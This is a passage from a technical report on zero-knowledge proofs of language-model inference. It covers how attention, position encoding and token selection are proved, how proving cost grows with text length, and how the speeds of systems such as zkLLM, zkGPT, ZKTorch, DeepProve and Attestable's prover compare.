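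DeepSeek-V3 compresses its keys and values into a smaller shared matrix. ZK-DeepSeek breaks this attention into eleven matrix products, two normalizations, two position encodings, an addition and a softmax. The compression adds matrix products and normalization but does not change the softmax proof.

### Rotary position encoding

The scores $QK^\top$ alone do not depend on the order of the tokens. Many models add this information with rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. For a pair $(q_0, q_1)$ at position $m$ and a fixed angle $\omega$, the result is

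$$q_0' = q_0 \cos(m\omega) - q_1 \sin(m\omega), \qquad q_1' = q_0 \sin(m\omega) + q_1 \cos(m\omega).$$

When the model multiplies a rotated query by a rotated key, the two rotations partly cancel, and the score depends only on the distance between the two positions.

The designer can compute all the sines and cosines in advance, because the angles depend only on the position and on which pair is being rotated, never on the prompt or the weights. The rounded values become part of the model's public definition, so they need no lookup tables. The rest is multiplication by known numbers and addition, so Sun and colleagues treat the encoding as a matrix product. The only non-arithmetic step is the rescaling afterward, if the system rescales at this point.

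An arithmetic operation can still take a long time to prove in a system that does not use sumcheck. ZK-DeepSeek stores the sines and cosines in a matrix, publishes hashes of its rows, and builds a separate proof for each head at each position, then merges the proofs. Proving the rotation of the queries for 128 heads of width 64 took 19,275 seconds, or more than five hours.

### Proving the choice of the next token

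In greedy decoding, the model always picks the token with the highest final score, an operation called argmax. This step doesn't need softmax, because the exponential is increasing, so the token with the highest score also has the highest probability.

Suppose the reply contains token $t$, with score $\ell_t$. The prover has to show that

$$\ell_t - \ell_j \ge 0 \quad \text{for every token } j \text{ in the vocabulary},$$

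and it does so with range lookups on the differences. This is easier than proving the maximum of a row of attention scores. There, the prover also had to show that $m$ was one of the scores. Here, the token is public, so the verifier knows which score $\ell_t$ has to be.

Quantization makes ties between tokens more likely, so the model's definition needs a rule for breaking them. Otherwise, the prover could choose among the tied tokens. If the tied token with the lowest index wins, the prover must show that $\ell_t - \ell_j$ is at least 1 for every $j < t$.

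ZK-DeepSeek includes a more general proof, which covers the sorting of a whole list. The prover supplies the sorted list and shows that each entry is at least as large as the one before. It also has to show that both lists contain the same numbers. For this, it compares the products

$$\prod_i (r - a_i) \quad\text{and}\quad \prod_i (r - b_i)$$

at a random point $r$. With $r = 10$, the lists (5, 2, 9) and (2, 5, 9) both give 40, while (2, 6, 9) gives 32. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two lists with different contents almost never give the same product in a large field. One end of the sorted list then contains the $k$ highest scores. DeepSeek-V3 needs such a selection in its feed-forward layers too, where it sends each token to only a few of many small networks called experts.

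Many services pick the next token at random, with probabilities given by softmax. To prove that it picked a token this way, the prover needs a random number that it did not choose. Sable derives this number from a seed that depends on a value chosen by the client, then uses inverse sampling to pick the token. Suppose three tokens have the weights 2,184, 1,536 and 423, which add up to 4,143, and the random number is 3,000. The first token covers the numbers from 0 to 2,183 and the second those from 2,184 to 3,719, so the model must pick the second. The prover uses two range checks to show that the random number is at least 2,184 and at most 3,719.

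Sable proves this choice for every token of a reply, along with the rule that ends the reply. According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check sampling. By default, each of its proofs covers the greedy choice of a single token.

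## How does the cost of proving attention grow with the length of the text?

Attention computes a score between each token and every token it can attend to, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of scores. The rest of the forward pass handles each token separately, so its computation doubles. If the text is long enough, attention takes up most of the proof. The length at which this happens depends on the model and on how many lookups and commitments the proof system needs for each score.

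### Counting the entries

Take a text of $n$ tokens and a model with $h$ attention heads and feed-forward width $f$, the number of activations per token. Each layer then has

$$h n^2 \text{ softmax entries} \quad\text{and}\quad n f \text{ activation entries.}$$

The number of softmax entries equals the number of feed-forward activations when the text length in tokens is $n = f/h$, where $f$ is the feed-forward width and $h$ is the number of attention heads per layer. Llama-2-13B has $f = 13{,}824$ and $h = 40$, so its softmax entries outnumber its activations once the text exceeds about 346 tokens.

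| Tokens | Softmax entries, all layers | Activation entries, all layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26 million | 71 million | 0.4 |
| 346 | 192 million | 191 million | 1.0 |
| 2,048 | 6.7 billion | 1.1 billion | 5.9 |
| 4,096 | 26.8 billion | 2.3 billion | 11.9 |

The causal mask makes almost half of the scores irrelevant. Skipping them leaves the prover with $n(n+1)/2$ entries per head and moves the crossover to about 690 tokens. The prover saves nothing if it keeps the full square and sets the masked entries to zero. Solberg skips whole tiles of 128 × 128 scores. At 4,096 tokens, the prover keeps 528 of the 1,024 tiles in each head.

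Each softmax entry also needs several lookups. Sun and colleagues use five digits per entry in zkLLM, so Llama-2-13B needs 33.6 billion digit lookups at 2,048 tokens. Bit decomposition would be far worse. The five 16-bit digits cover 80 bits, so the prover would have to commit to 537 billion bits.

Llama-2 uses SwiGLU, and zkLLM proves the sigmoid inside it with the same digit method as softmax. Each activation therefore needs at least as many lookups as a softmax entry, so softmax lookups don't outnumber activation lookups until the text reaches several hundred tokens. If the model used ReLU, with two lookups per activation, this would happen at only 138 tokens.

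### What the measurements show

The count leaves out the separate lookups that each rescaling and normalization needs. It also leaves out the work of covering all the weights, which every proof must do however short the text is.

Softmax takes a smaller share of zkLLM's proving time than the entry counts suggest. Meta's OPT-2.7B and OPT-6.7B both have 32 layers and 32 heads, so they have the same number of softmax entries for texts of the same length. At 2,048 tokens, Sun and colleagues needed 352 seconds to prove the smaller model and 548 seconds to prove the larger. The larger model is 1.6 times as wide, so its weight matrices have 2.56 times as many entries. If all the work outside softmax grew by that factor, it would make up 59% of the 548 seconds. If it grew more slowly, its share would be higher.

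Solberg's measurements of Sable allow a finer breakdown, because he proved the same number of tokens both as four short texts and as one long one. The model was Qwen2.5-32B, with 64 layers, 40 heads and $f = 27{,}648$. Suppose the proving time consists of a fixed part, a part proportional to the number of tokens, and a part proportional to the square of each text's length. The three timings then determine all three parts:

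| Texts in one proof | Fixed | Per token | Quadratic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 4,096 tokens | 39 s | 42 s | 12 s | 92.5 s |
| Four of 4,096 tokens | 39 s | 166 s | 48 s | 253.1 s |
| One of 16,384 tokens | 39 s | 166 s | 193 s | 397.5 s |

A model with three unknowns can fit any three timings, so the fit alone doesn't test the model. But the result agrees with other evidence. The quadratic part accounts for 48% of the time at 16,384 tokens, and Solberg puts attention at about half of the work at that length. The tiles he keeps contain 346 billion softmax entries, equal to 48% of the 720 billion lookups in the whole proof.

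By this breakdown, the quadratic part overtakes the per-token part only at about 14,000 tokens. The entry count for this model, with masked scores skipped, would put the crossover at about 1,400. The estimates differ because Sable needs one lookup per softmax entry but about twelve other lookups for every activation, most of them for rounding. The entry count is therefore useful for predicting how attention grows, but not for predicting the crossover.

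For very short texts, most of the proving time is fixed and doesn't depend on length. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a study of how quantization affects proving time, includes tests of DeepProve on the small and medium versions of GPT-2. Increasing the length eightfold, from 4 to 32 tokens, multiplied the proving time by only about 1.8. If the growth is linear over this range, the fixed part equals the time added by about 31 tokens, which is almost nine tenths of the total for a 4-token text. Each setting was measured only once, but the effect is large.

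### Commitments and memory

In zkLLM, the prover commits to nine numbers for each attention score: the score, its five digits, two exponentials from lookup tables, and the resulting attention weight. Each lookup adds an inverse, which brings the total to at least fourteen. The inverses take the most work because they are full-size field elements.

Proving attention for one layer of Llama-2-13B at 2,048 tokens involves 2.3 billion numbers. At 32 bytes each, they would fill 75 GB, but the graphics processor that Sun and colleagues used had 40 GB. They measured peak memory use of 23.1 GB, so the prover cannot have held a whole layer in this form at once. A single head needs only 1.9 GB, so the prover could fit the work in memory at this length by processing the heads in turn or storing the digits compactly. At 16,384 tokens, a single head would need 120 GB in the same 32-byte form.

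The verifier's work grows more slowly than the prover's. Hyrax commitments grow with the square root of the number of committed values, so a commitment to $n^2$ values grows in proportion to $n$. Doubling the length of the text therefore quadruples the prover's work on attention but only doubles the verifier's.

Sable's prover commits to much less, because the attention weight is the only number it commits to for each score. Sable proves its lookups with LogUp-GKR, so there are no inverses to commit to. The prover also doesn't need to commit to the scores themselves, since sumcheck reduces every claim about them to claims about the queries and keys.

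The proof for 16,384 tokens requires committing to 638 billion numbers, which take up about 2.5 TB at four bytes each. Solberg's prover therefore goes through the model twice and never holds more than one layer's values at a time. In the first pass, it commits to each layer's values, then discards them and keeps only the layer's input. In the second pass, it recomputes the values from that input and proves the layer. Recomputing the values takes little time compared with the proof.

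This makes the memory requirement independent of the number of layers, but the requirement still grows with the square of the text's length. At 16,384 tokens, one layer has 5.4 billion attention weights, which take up 22 GB at four bytes each. At 32,768 tokens, they would take up 86 GB. Solberg's graphics processor has 96 GB, and his trial with a text of that length ran out of memory while computing the first layer's values.

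### The score matrix without sumcheck

All these figures assume that sumcheck proves the matrix products in attention, $QK^\top$ and the product of the attention weights with $V$. Proof systems that compile a model into a general-purpose circuit often write out each multiplication as a separate constraint instead. *NANOZK* works this way and gives a count for one head of width $d = 256$ and a text of 128 tokens. Each of the two products takes $n^2 d$ multiplications, so together they need

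$$2 n^2 d = 2 \cdot 128^2 \cdot 256 \approx 8.4 \text{ million}$$

constraints. Softmax needs lookups for only $n^2 = 16{,}384$ entries, so the matrix products, which are the easy part for sumcheck, dominate the proof.

With sumcheck, the prover reduces each matrix to a single row or column. This takes about $2nd$ multiplications for $QK^\top$ and about $n^2 + nd$ for the product with $V$. The total in this example is about 115,000 multiplications, or 1/73 of the number of constraints. *NANOZK* mentions sumcheck as a possible improvement but does not use it.

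The difference matters more in a large model such as Llama-2-13B. At 2,048 tokens, writing out both matrix products would take 1.7 trillion constraints, or 256 for every softmax entry, while sumcheck needs about 8 billion multiplications, roughly one per entry. The work still grows with $n^2$ in both methods, but sumcheck removes the factor $2d$, so softmax again becomes the part of attention that takes the most work to prove.

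### One pass for a finished reply

The largest saving comes from the number of passes. A model generates a reply one token at a time, with a forward pass for each token. The simplest way to prove the reply is to prove each of these passes separately. For a reply of $m$ tokens to a very short prompt, the passes cover 1, 2, 3 and so on up to $m$ tokens. Their softmax entries add up to

$$h\,(1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + m^2) \approx \frac{h m^3}{3}$$

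per layer. A single pass over the finished text has $h m^2$ softmax entries, fewer by a factor of $m/3$. The number of activations falls by a factor of about $m/2$, and the prover covers the weights once instead of $m$ times. With 2,000 tokens, the three factors are about 667, 1,000 and 2,000.

A transcript proof uses this single pass, which the causal mask makes possible. The prover runs the model on the prompt and the reply together, then shows that each token of the reply follows from the model's scores at the position before it. The last token of the reply is not an input, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 1,000 tokens require a pass over 1,999 positions.

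Checking the model's token choices adds very little work to the proof. The Sable proofs above cover mostly prompt, with 16 generated tokens at the end, but Solberg finds that the work depends on the total length and hardly on how it divides into prompt and reply. If the model had generated all 4,096 tokens, comparing each chosen token with the whole vocabulary of 152,064 would take 623 million lookups, compared with the 108 billion that the proof makes anyway.

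Ordinary servers avoid much of the repeated work by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens. A prover could similarly commit to the stored keys and values and prove only the new row of attention scores at each step. This would avoid proving earlier scores again, but each proof would still have to cover all the model's weights, even though it verifies only one new token.

The prover can't start a transcript proof until the reply is finished, so a client who wants to check each token before the next one appears needs a separate proof for each token. Separate proofs are also enough for an auditor who only wants to check one token of a long reply.

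### zkAgent

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *zkAgent*, apply transcript proofs to agents, language models that call external tools such as web services or programs. Their proof covers every step from choosing embeddings to choosing output tokens. On GPT-2 with a transcript of 512 tokens, proving took 0.40 seconds per token, or about 205 seconds in total. They report that this is 767 times as fast as zkGPT, the system by Qu and colleagues. Verification took 0.42 seconds, compared with 4,361.09 seconds for zkGPT, which makes it 10,384 times as fast.

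A factor of 767 implies that zkGPT would need about 307 seconds per token, but Qu and colleagues reported 21.8 seconds for a complete proof. The cost model explains most of this gap. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026), a proposal to replace cryptocurrency mining's hash puzzles with language model inference, lists the small GPT-2 as having 12 layers, 12 heads and $f = 3{,}072$. If masked scores are skipped, a pass over 32 tokens, the length Qu and colleagues tested, has about 105,000 softmax and activation entries per layer. If zkGPT has to prove one pass for every token of a 512-token text, the average pass has 1.3 million entries per layer, 12.6 times as many. Multiplying 21.8 seconds by 12.6 gives 274 seconds per token, close to the 307.

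By the same count, most of the 767-fold speedup comes from using a transcript proof, so other systems could gain it too. The 512 separate passes have 214 times as many entries as a single pass over the finished text, which leaves a factor of at most 3.6 for everything else, including a better proof system and any difference in hardware. That factor is probably smaller, because the count ignores the weights, which the separate passes cover 512 times.

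A transcript proof is only valid if the single pass gives the same values as the original generation, and quantization can make them differ. Suppose a system stores numbers as integers from −127 to 127 and sets the scale by the largest value in the text. While that value is 1.27, the step size is 0.01, and two candidate tokens' scores of 0.54 and 0.51 are stored as 54 and 51. If a later token brings a value of 12.7, the step size for the whole text rises to 0.1. Both scores are then stored as 5, and the model may pick the other token. This lets later text change an earlier choice, which the causal mask is supposed to prevent.

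Wang and colleagues prevent this with a quantization scheme whose scales depend on the weights and not on the input. Each position therefore has the same scale during generation and in the final pass. They also describe the scheme as unconditionally complete, meaning that an honest prover can produce a proof for any prompt.

This requires limits on the size of every intermediate value that hold for all possible inputs. Normalization makes such limits possible. After LayerNorm, apart from its learned scale and shift, a row of $d$ numbers has a Euclidean length of at most $\sqrt{d}$. Its dot product with a column of weights $w$ therefore cannot exceed $\sqrt{d}\,\lVert w \rVert$, where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the Euclidean length of the column. With $d = 768$ and $\lVert w \rVert = 2$, the limit is about 55. These limits can be far above the values that occur in practice, so they reduce precision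 or require larger tables.

Sable solves the first problem differently, by fixing some scales in advance and choosing others separately for each position. But it takes a few of its ranges from sample text, and if a prompt produces a value outside them, even an honest prover has to abort the proof.

An agent's transcript also contains the results of its tool calls, which the model did not generate. A dishonest provider could invent a result to steer the model, and a proof of the forward pass would still be valid. Wang and colleagues therefore attach a further proof to each result. For data from a website, they use a zkTLS proof, which shows that the data came from a particular server over an encrypted connection. For a program, they use a proof from a zkVM, a proof system that can run ordinary code. In a test with a real coding assistant session, proving everything took 99.74 seconds and verifying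 it took 0.28 seconds.

### Does a 2,000-token reply take 18 days to prove?

According to an often repeated estimate, zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply. The estimate comes from multiplying the 803 seconds that Sun and colleagues report for Llama-2-13B by 2,000, which gives 18.6 days.

However, the estimate is too high by a factor of about 2,000, because the 803 seconds already cover 2,048 tokens, the sample length Sun and colleagues used for all their models. The time per token is therefore 0.39 seconds. Solberg's figure for zkLLM, 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token, is likewise 803 seconds divided by 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens. A transcript proof for a prompt and reply totaling 2,048 tokens would take about 13 minutes.

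zkLLM would need some additions before it could prove a transcript. It treats the embedded text as a public input, so the verifier would have to compute the embeddings or check a proof of them. It would also have to prove the choice of every token in the reply. For Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that means at most 65.5 million comparisons, about 1% of the number of softmax entries. A harder problem is the tolerance in zkLLM's softmax, because a long reply has more places where two tokens are nearly tied.

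Even with a separate proof for every token, 18.6 days would be close to the maximum, because that figure assumes that the first token of the reply already needs a pass over 2,048 tokens. With a short prompt, the early passes are much shorter, so the total would be about 6 days if proving time grew with the square of the length, and about 9 if it grew in proportion to the length. The total would approach 18.6 days only if the weights took up nearly all of the proving time or the prompt were much longer than the reply.

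## How fast are the complete systems built between 2024 and 2026?

In 2024, zkLLM proved about 2.6 tokens a second for a model with 13 billion parameters. In August 2026, the startup Attestable reported 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion. If the work is proportional to the number of tokens times the number of parameters, the newer system does roughly 50 times as much per second, partly because it runs on a newer graphics processor. Most other published systems are harder to compare because each team times something different.

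The table below includes two systems that this report has not yet discussed. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) describes the first, a compiler that turns many kinds of neural network into proofs. Its time for Meta's Llama-2-7B comes from *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper about checking outputs by recomputing them. The second system is Attestable's, and its figures come from the company's blog, as collected in noze's analysis *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* (August 2026). A dash marks a figure that the headline results leave out.

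| System | Model | Hardware | What one timing covers | Proving | Verification | Proof size | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B | One A100 graphics processor | A pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 s | 3.95 s | 188 kB | Yes, as published |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 16-core processor | A pass over 32 tokens | 21.8 s | 0.35 s | 101 KB | No |
| ZKTorch (2025) | Llama-2-7B | — | One "token" | 2,646 s | — | — | No |
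| ZK-DeepSeek (2025) | DeepSeek-V3 design | — | Rotating the queries of 128 heads | 19,275 s | — | — | No |
| *NANOZK* (2026) | One layer of width 128 | One processor, 64 GB of memory | One layer | 94.2 s | 1.7 s for attention | 5.7 KB | No |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | One machine | One token of a finished text | 0.34 s | 1 to 3.7 s | — | No |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | One machine | One token of a finished text | 0.70 s | 1 to 3.7 s | — | No |
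| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 graphics processor | One token of a 16K text | 0.019 s | 0.16 to 0.65 s | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB | — |

### zkLLM: 13 billion parameters on one graphics processor

The 803 seconds for Llama-2-13B do not include the one-time commitment to the weights, which took another 986 seconds. Sun and colleagues also tested six sizes of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Across that range, the commitment time grew 108-fold, about as much as the number of parameters, while the proving time grew less than tenfold, from 73.9 to 713 seconds. They say the proving time grew more slowly because the intermediate computations differ less between models than the weights do, and because larger arrays use more of a graphics processor's capacity.

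zkLLM gets its speed from tlookup and from running nearly every step of the prover in parallel. Sun and colleagues found that, on the same hardware, it was about 50 times as fast as zkML, a general-purpose system from 2022. However, zkML ran out of memory on models bigger than the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, so the comparison for those models relies on estimated times.

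### zkGPT: more from an ordinary processor

Qu and colleagues proved a pass of GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds without a graphics processor. They compared this with four other systems:

| System | Proving | Verification | Data sent to the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | 6,096 s | — | 6.85 GB |
| ZKML | 4,026 s | 12.1 s | 7.8 KB |
| Lu and colleagues | 112.3 s | 31.4 s | 2.24 GB |
| zkLLM, on an A100 | 15.8 s | 0.54 s | 126 KB |
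| zkGPT | 21.8 s | 0.35 s | 101 KB |

zkGPT's 185-fold speedup over ZKML, a 2024 successor to zkML, is well supported because both systems ran with 32 threads. Most of the speedup comes from the choice of proof system. Without its special optimizations, zkGPT took 52.3 seconds, which is 77 times as fast as ZKML. Qu and colleagues attribute this mainly to avoiding the fast Fourier transforms that ZKML's proof system, a variant of Plonk, needs for its polynomials. The optimizations account for the remaining factor of 2.4.

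The 279-fold speedup over Hao and colleagues is weaker evidence. The software from Hao and colleagues was not public, so Qu and colleagues added up the times reported in that paper, which covers individual non-linear functions but no complete language model. The speedup over Lu and colleagues depends on network speed, because Qu and colleagues count communication as proving time. They assume a connection of 500 megabits per second, at which sending 2.24 GB takes about 36 seconds. Excluding that transfer time would reduce the speedup from 5.1-fold to about 3.5-fold.

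The optimizations include constraint fusion and circuit squeeze. GKR proves a computation one layer at a time, and all threads have to wait for each other in every round of every sumcheck. If the circuit has many narrow layers, the threads spend much of their time waiting, which is the problem that circuit squeeze solves.

Each layer uses the results of the one before, but the prover has already run the model and knows every intermediate value. It has also committed to the rounded values, since the range checks need them, so it can start from those values to check a rounding in the seventh transformer layer without first working through the proofs for other layers. Qu and colleagues place all these checks side by side in the same few circuit layers, which makes the circuit wide and shallow. They also stack the matrix products, using an extra index to identify each product, so that one sumcheck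 covers many of them. This cut the time for the layer-by-layer sumchecks from 20.3 to 5.7 seconds, and the total time from 36.5 to 21.8 seconds.

Qu and colleagues also cut the proving time for all of GPT-2's matrix products from 9.8 to 1.5 seconds on one thread. Most of the work in proving a product is shrinking each matrix to a single row or column. Sumcheck needs dimensions that are powers of two, so a 768 × 3,072 weight matrix becomes 1,024 × 4,096, and 44% of its entries are padding. The prover skips these zeros. The other entries are small integers, so the prover can compute their products with the random weights used to shrink the matrix in advance and look them up. It also groups the calculation so that it needs about half as many multiplications.

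zkLLM was still faster on GPT-2, at 15.8 seconds. Qu and colleagues argue that their system would probably win on equal hardware, since an A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second and their processor only 10.2 trillion. That comparison overstates the gap. The 312 trillion refers to low-precision matrix arithmetic, which is of little use for multiplying 254-bit field elements.

### ZKTorch: a compiler for many kinds of model

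A proof system built for GPT-2 may not work for a model with a different activation function, and zkLLM cannot produce proofs for image-recognition networks. ZKTorch takes a model in a standard file format and translates it into "basic blocks", small operations that each have their own proof protocol. It supports 61 types of layer, enough for every model in the edge-computing part of MLPerf, a common industry benchmark. It handles lookups with a protocol called cq, whose proving time does not depend on the size of the table. ZKTorch's commitments need a trusted setup.

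A large model has a great many basic blocks, and a separate proof for each would add up to a very large total proof. Chen and colleagues therefore merge the proofs by accumulation, also known as folding. A simple example shows how it works. Suppose a prover claims that $a_1 b_1 = c_1$ and $a_2 b_2 = c_2$. The prover commits to the cross term $e = a_1 b_2 + a_2 b_1$, the verifier picks a random $\gamma$, and both claims become one:

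$$(a_1 + \gamma a_2)(b_1 + \gamma b_2) = c_1 + \gamma e + \gamma^2 c_2.$$

For $2 \cdot 3 = 6$ and $4 \cdot 5 = 20$, the cross term is 22. With $\gamma = 10$, the left side of the folded equation is $42 \cdot 53 = 2{,}226$, and the right side is $6 + 220 + 2{,}000$, also 2,226. If the prover claims that $4 \cdot 5 = 21$, the right side becomes 2,326. In a field of 97 elements, the two sides are then 92 and 95, so the verifier rejects the claim. The equation can hold for at most two values of $\gamma$, whatever cross term a cheating prover commits to.

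ZKTorch folds commitments in the same way. At the end, the verifier checks one equation for each kind of block instead of one for every block. An earlier scheme, Mira, could only fold new proofs into a running total one after another. Chen and colleagues treat each new proof as its own running total, so any two can merge. Folding 1,024 proofs still takes 1,023 steps, but many machines or threads can share the steps and finish in ten rounds. Chen and colleagues report that this makes proving up to six times as fast. Their compiler also rearranges the model before proving, which makes proving up to 4.8 times as fast and proofs up to 2,398 times smaller.

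According to Karvonen and colleagues, proving Llama-2-7B takes about 44 minutes (2,646 seconds) per token. Chen and colleagues estimate that a general-purpose proof system could take hundreds of hours to prove one inference with the same model.

### ZK-DeepSeek: proofs about proofs

ZK-DeepSeek is designed for DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. It cuts every large matrix into short segments, proves each segment separately and merges the results. For a product $Y = XW$, where $Y$ has $b$ columns, it checks an identity at a random number $z$:

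$$\sum_{i,j} z^{ib+j}\, Y_{ij} = \sum_k \Bigl(\sum_i z^{ib} X_{ik}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_j z^{j} W_{kj}\Bigr).$$

Each column of $X$ and each row of $W$ shrinks to one number, much as in the sumcheck method. With $z = 10$ and the 2 × 2 matrices from the second section, the two terms on the right are $301 \cdot 65$ and $402 \cdot 87$. Their sum is 54,539, which matches the left side. For an $a \times n$ matrix times an $n \times b$ matrix, this takes on the order of $an + nb$ constraints instead of $anb$. The prover can also reuse its proofs for the segments of $W$ in every later request, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*.

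The merging uses recursive composition. A verifier's check is a computation, so a prover can prove that it ran the check and the result was "accept". To merge two proofs, the prover proves that both pass verification. The new proof is no larger than the old ones, and a verifier who accepts it doesn't need them. Ten levels of merging reduce the proofs of 1,024 segments to one, and its size and checking time don't depend on the size of the model.

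Recursion is technically difficult because a proof on an elliptic curve handles arithmetic in one finite field, but checking the proof requires arithmetic in another. ZK-DeepSeek uses Pickles, a Mina blockchain system that alternates between two curves. Each curve's proofs can efficiently handle the arithmetic needed to check proofs on the other.

The final proof is short and quick to check, but the prover has more work because each merge requires proving a verifier's computation as well as the model's. The 19,275 seconds in the table cover only rotating the queries. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so at that speed this step alone would take the same machine almost 14 days. The figure of 671 billion parameters describes the architecture that the framework can express, so comparing it with zkLLM's 13 billion doesn't show which system is faster.

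### One proof for each layer

*NANOZK* also splits the model, but keeps the proofs separate. Each transformer layer gets one proof for attention and one for the feed-forward part. The input used in each proof must match the output of the one before it. Otherwise, a cheating provider could prove every layer correctly but give the fifth layer an input that the fourth never produced.

A chain of hashes prevents this. The prover makes a commitment $B_\ell$ to the output of layer $\ell$ and computes

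$$c_\ell = H(c_{\ell-1},\, B_\ell,\, \ell),$$

where $H$ is the hash function SHA-256. The proof for layer $\ell$ shows that its input and output match the commitments at its two ends. The verifier checks every proof and confirms that each layer's output link is the next layer's input link. The prover computes the hashes outside the proofs, which saves about 25,000 constraints for each hash.

The prover can prove the layers in any order, because it knows all intermediate values after running the model. Twelve machines could prove twelve layers at the same time. On a single processor, proving them in parallel was only 2.66 times as fast as proving them one at a time, because the cores compete for shared cache memory. The proofs for 12 layers total about 83 KB, and this size grows with the number of layers, though recursion would prevent that.

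The measurements cover only layers much smaller than those in a real language model. A complete layer took 94.2 seconds at width 128, and the prover ran out of memory at width 256. GPT-2 has a width of 768, for which *NANOZK* projects 68 seconds per layer on a graphics processor, or about 14 minutes for all 12 layers in sequence. The projection assumes that a graphics processor would be 15 to 30 times as fast, based partly on another product's benchmarks.

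The shortest verification time, 22 milliseconds, is for a feed-forward proof of any width. Checking an attention proof takes 1.7 seconds at width 128 and 3.4 seconds at width 256. For 12 layers of width 256, the attention proofs alone would take about 41 seconds to check.

An auditor can save time by checking only some layers. *NANOZK* ranks them by Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the output depends on a layer's weights. For GPT-2, the top half of the ranking accounts for 64.7% of the total sensitivity, compared with 54.3% for a random half. But skipping layers gives up soundness, because a provider who can guess which ones the auditor will skip can change them without being detected.

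### DeepProve and distributed proving

Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve produces transcript proofs at 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, which they describe as 20 to 60 times as fast as the state of the art. The GPT-2 rate, one token every 0.34 seconds, is close to zkAgent's 0.40 seconds.

The DeepProve paper describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as limited to components such as softmax. That is too harsh on zkLLM, since Sun and colleagues report times for complete passes. But DeepProve covers more of what a customer would want to check, because both older systems skip the embedding and zkLLM also skips the choice of tokens.

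DeepProve reaches 1,855 tokens a minute when the work is split across several machines. If that figure is for GPT-2, this is 10.7 times as fast as one machine. Splitting the work also reduces the memory each machine needs, which can matter more than speed when a proof would not fit on one machine.

Sumcheck is easy to distribute because a sum can be split into partial sums. Suppose a table with $2^{30}$ entries is split evenly among 16 machines, so each holds $2^{26}$ entries. In each of the first 26 rounds, every machine computes the round's polynomial for its own part and sends a few numbers to a coordinator, which adds them up and returns the next challenge. After that, each machine's part has shrunk to a single value for each polynomial involved, and the coordinator finishes the last four rounds alone. Very little data crosses the network, but every machine has to wait for the slowest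 one in each round.

Distributed proving can produce proofs at a higher rate while using more total machine time per proof. For example, sixteen machines that finish a proof ten times as fast as one machine use 1.6 times as much machine time. Comparing two provers therefore requires the number of machines as well as the rate.

OpenLLM, from August 2026, combines reusable blocks that don't depend on the architecture, as in ZKTorch, with short non-interactive proofs for each kind of non-linear function, both described above. Yang and colleagues report smaller proofs and less work for the verifier, and say that the complete system outperforms earlier ones. They give comparisons but no headline timings, so OpenLLM is not in the table.

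### Attestable's alpha results

Three mathematicians founded the Israeli company Attestable in 2025. It raised $20 million in August 2026, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. Its technology chief, Shahar Papini, is one of the two inventors of LogUp-GKR. In its funding announcement, the company wrote that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been "considered impossible" and that it had solved the problem.

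Its technical blog post is more cautious and calls the benchmarks "alpha results". With Google's Gemma 4 31B on one H100, the prover handled 53 tokens a second for a single 16K-token text and 77 tokens a second for four 4K-token texts. The post gives no total proving time. If the rate counts every position in the text, the long text took about 5 minutes and the four shorter ones took about 3.5 minutes together.

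Attestable's speed is plausible given the results for Solberg's Sable, which ran on a different graphics processor with a 32-billion-parameter model. Sable proved 41 tokens per second for one text of 16,384 tokens and 65 tokens per second for four texts of 4,096 tokens each. Both systems slow down by a similar factor on the long text, as expected, because attention's computation grows quadratically with text length. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so the comparison does not show that Attestable's proofs hide the weights at that speed.

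The company has published very little about the proof system. noze found no published name, finite field or soundness analysis for it, and none of the security settings needed to calculate the chance that a false proof would pass. Attestable states that its proofs offer 100 bits of security and would withstand quantum computers, but as of August 12 nobody outside the company could check this or rerun the benchmarks. It is reasonable to guess from Papini's earlier work that the lookups use LogUp-GKR.

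According to the post, the prover is currently limited to 16K tokens, one sixteenth of Gemma 4 31B's context window. It also converts matrix products to 8-bit integers, although it proves non-linear operations in floating-point arithmetic. Three months later, according to Razzaq, Anthropic's FlashProve reached 110 tokens a second on one H100 with a 400-billion-parameter model.

### Why ratios between papers mislead

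The word "token" causes the most confusion because it can mean a generated token, which may require its own forward pass, or one of many positions in a single pass. ZKTorch takes 2,646 seconds "per token" for Llama-2-7B, and zkLLM takes 620 seconds for the same model. If both figures are for one pass, zkLLM is 4.3 times as fast. But zkLLM's 620 seconds cover 2,048 positions, or about 0.3 seconds each. If ZKTorch's figure is for a single position, zkLLM is more than 8,700 times as fast. The correct ratio depends on how much text ZKTorch's pass covered.

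Comparing DeepProve with zkGPT gives a similar result. zkGPT proves one pass over 32 tokens in 21.8 seconds. If every generated token needs such a pass, DeepProve is 63 times as fast on GPT-2. Per position, it is only twice as fast. The larger ratio is a fair comparison for a customer who wants a whole reply proved, but as with zkAgent, nearly all of the speedup comes from the transcript proof.

Speed per token depends on the length of the text, even within one system. Qu and colleagues measured 15.8 seconds for zkLLM on GPT-2, presumably with the same 32 tokens they used for zkGPT. Sun and colleagues measured 73.9 seconds for zkLLM on the smallest OPT model, which is almost the same size, with 2,048 tokens. Both tests used an A100. The times per token are 0.49 and 0.036 seconds, so zkLLM appears 14 times as fast on the longer text because the fixed work is spread over more tokens.

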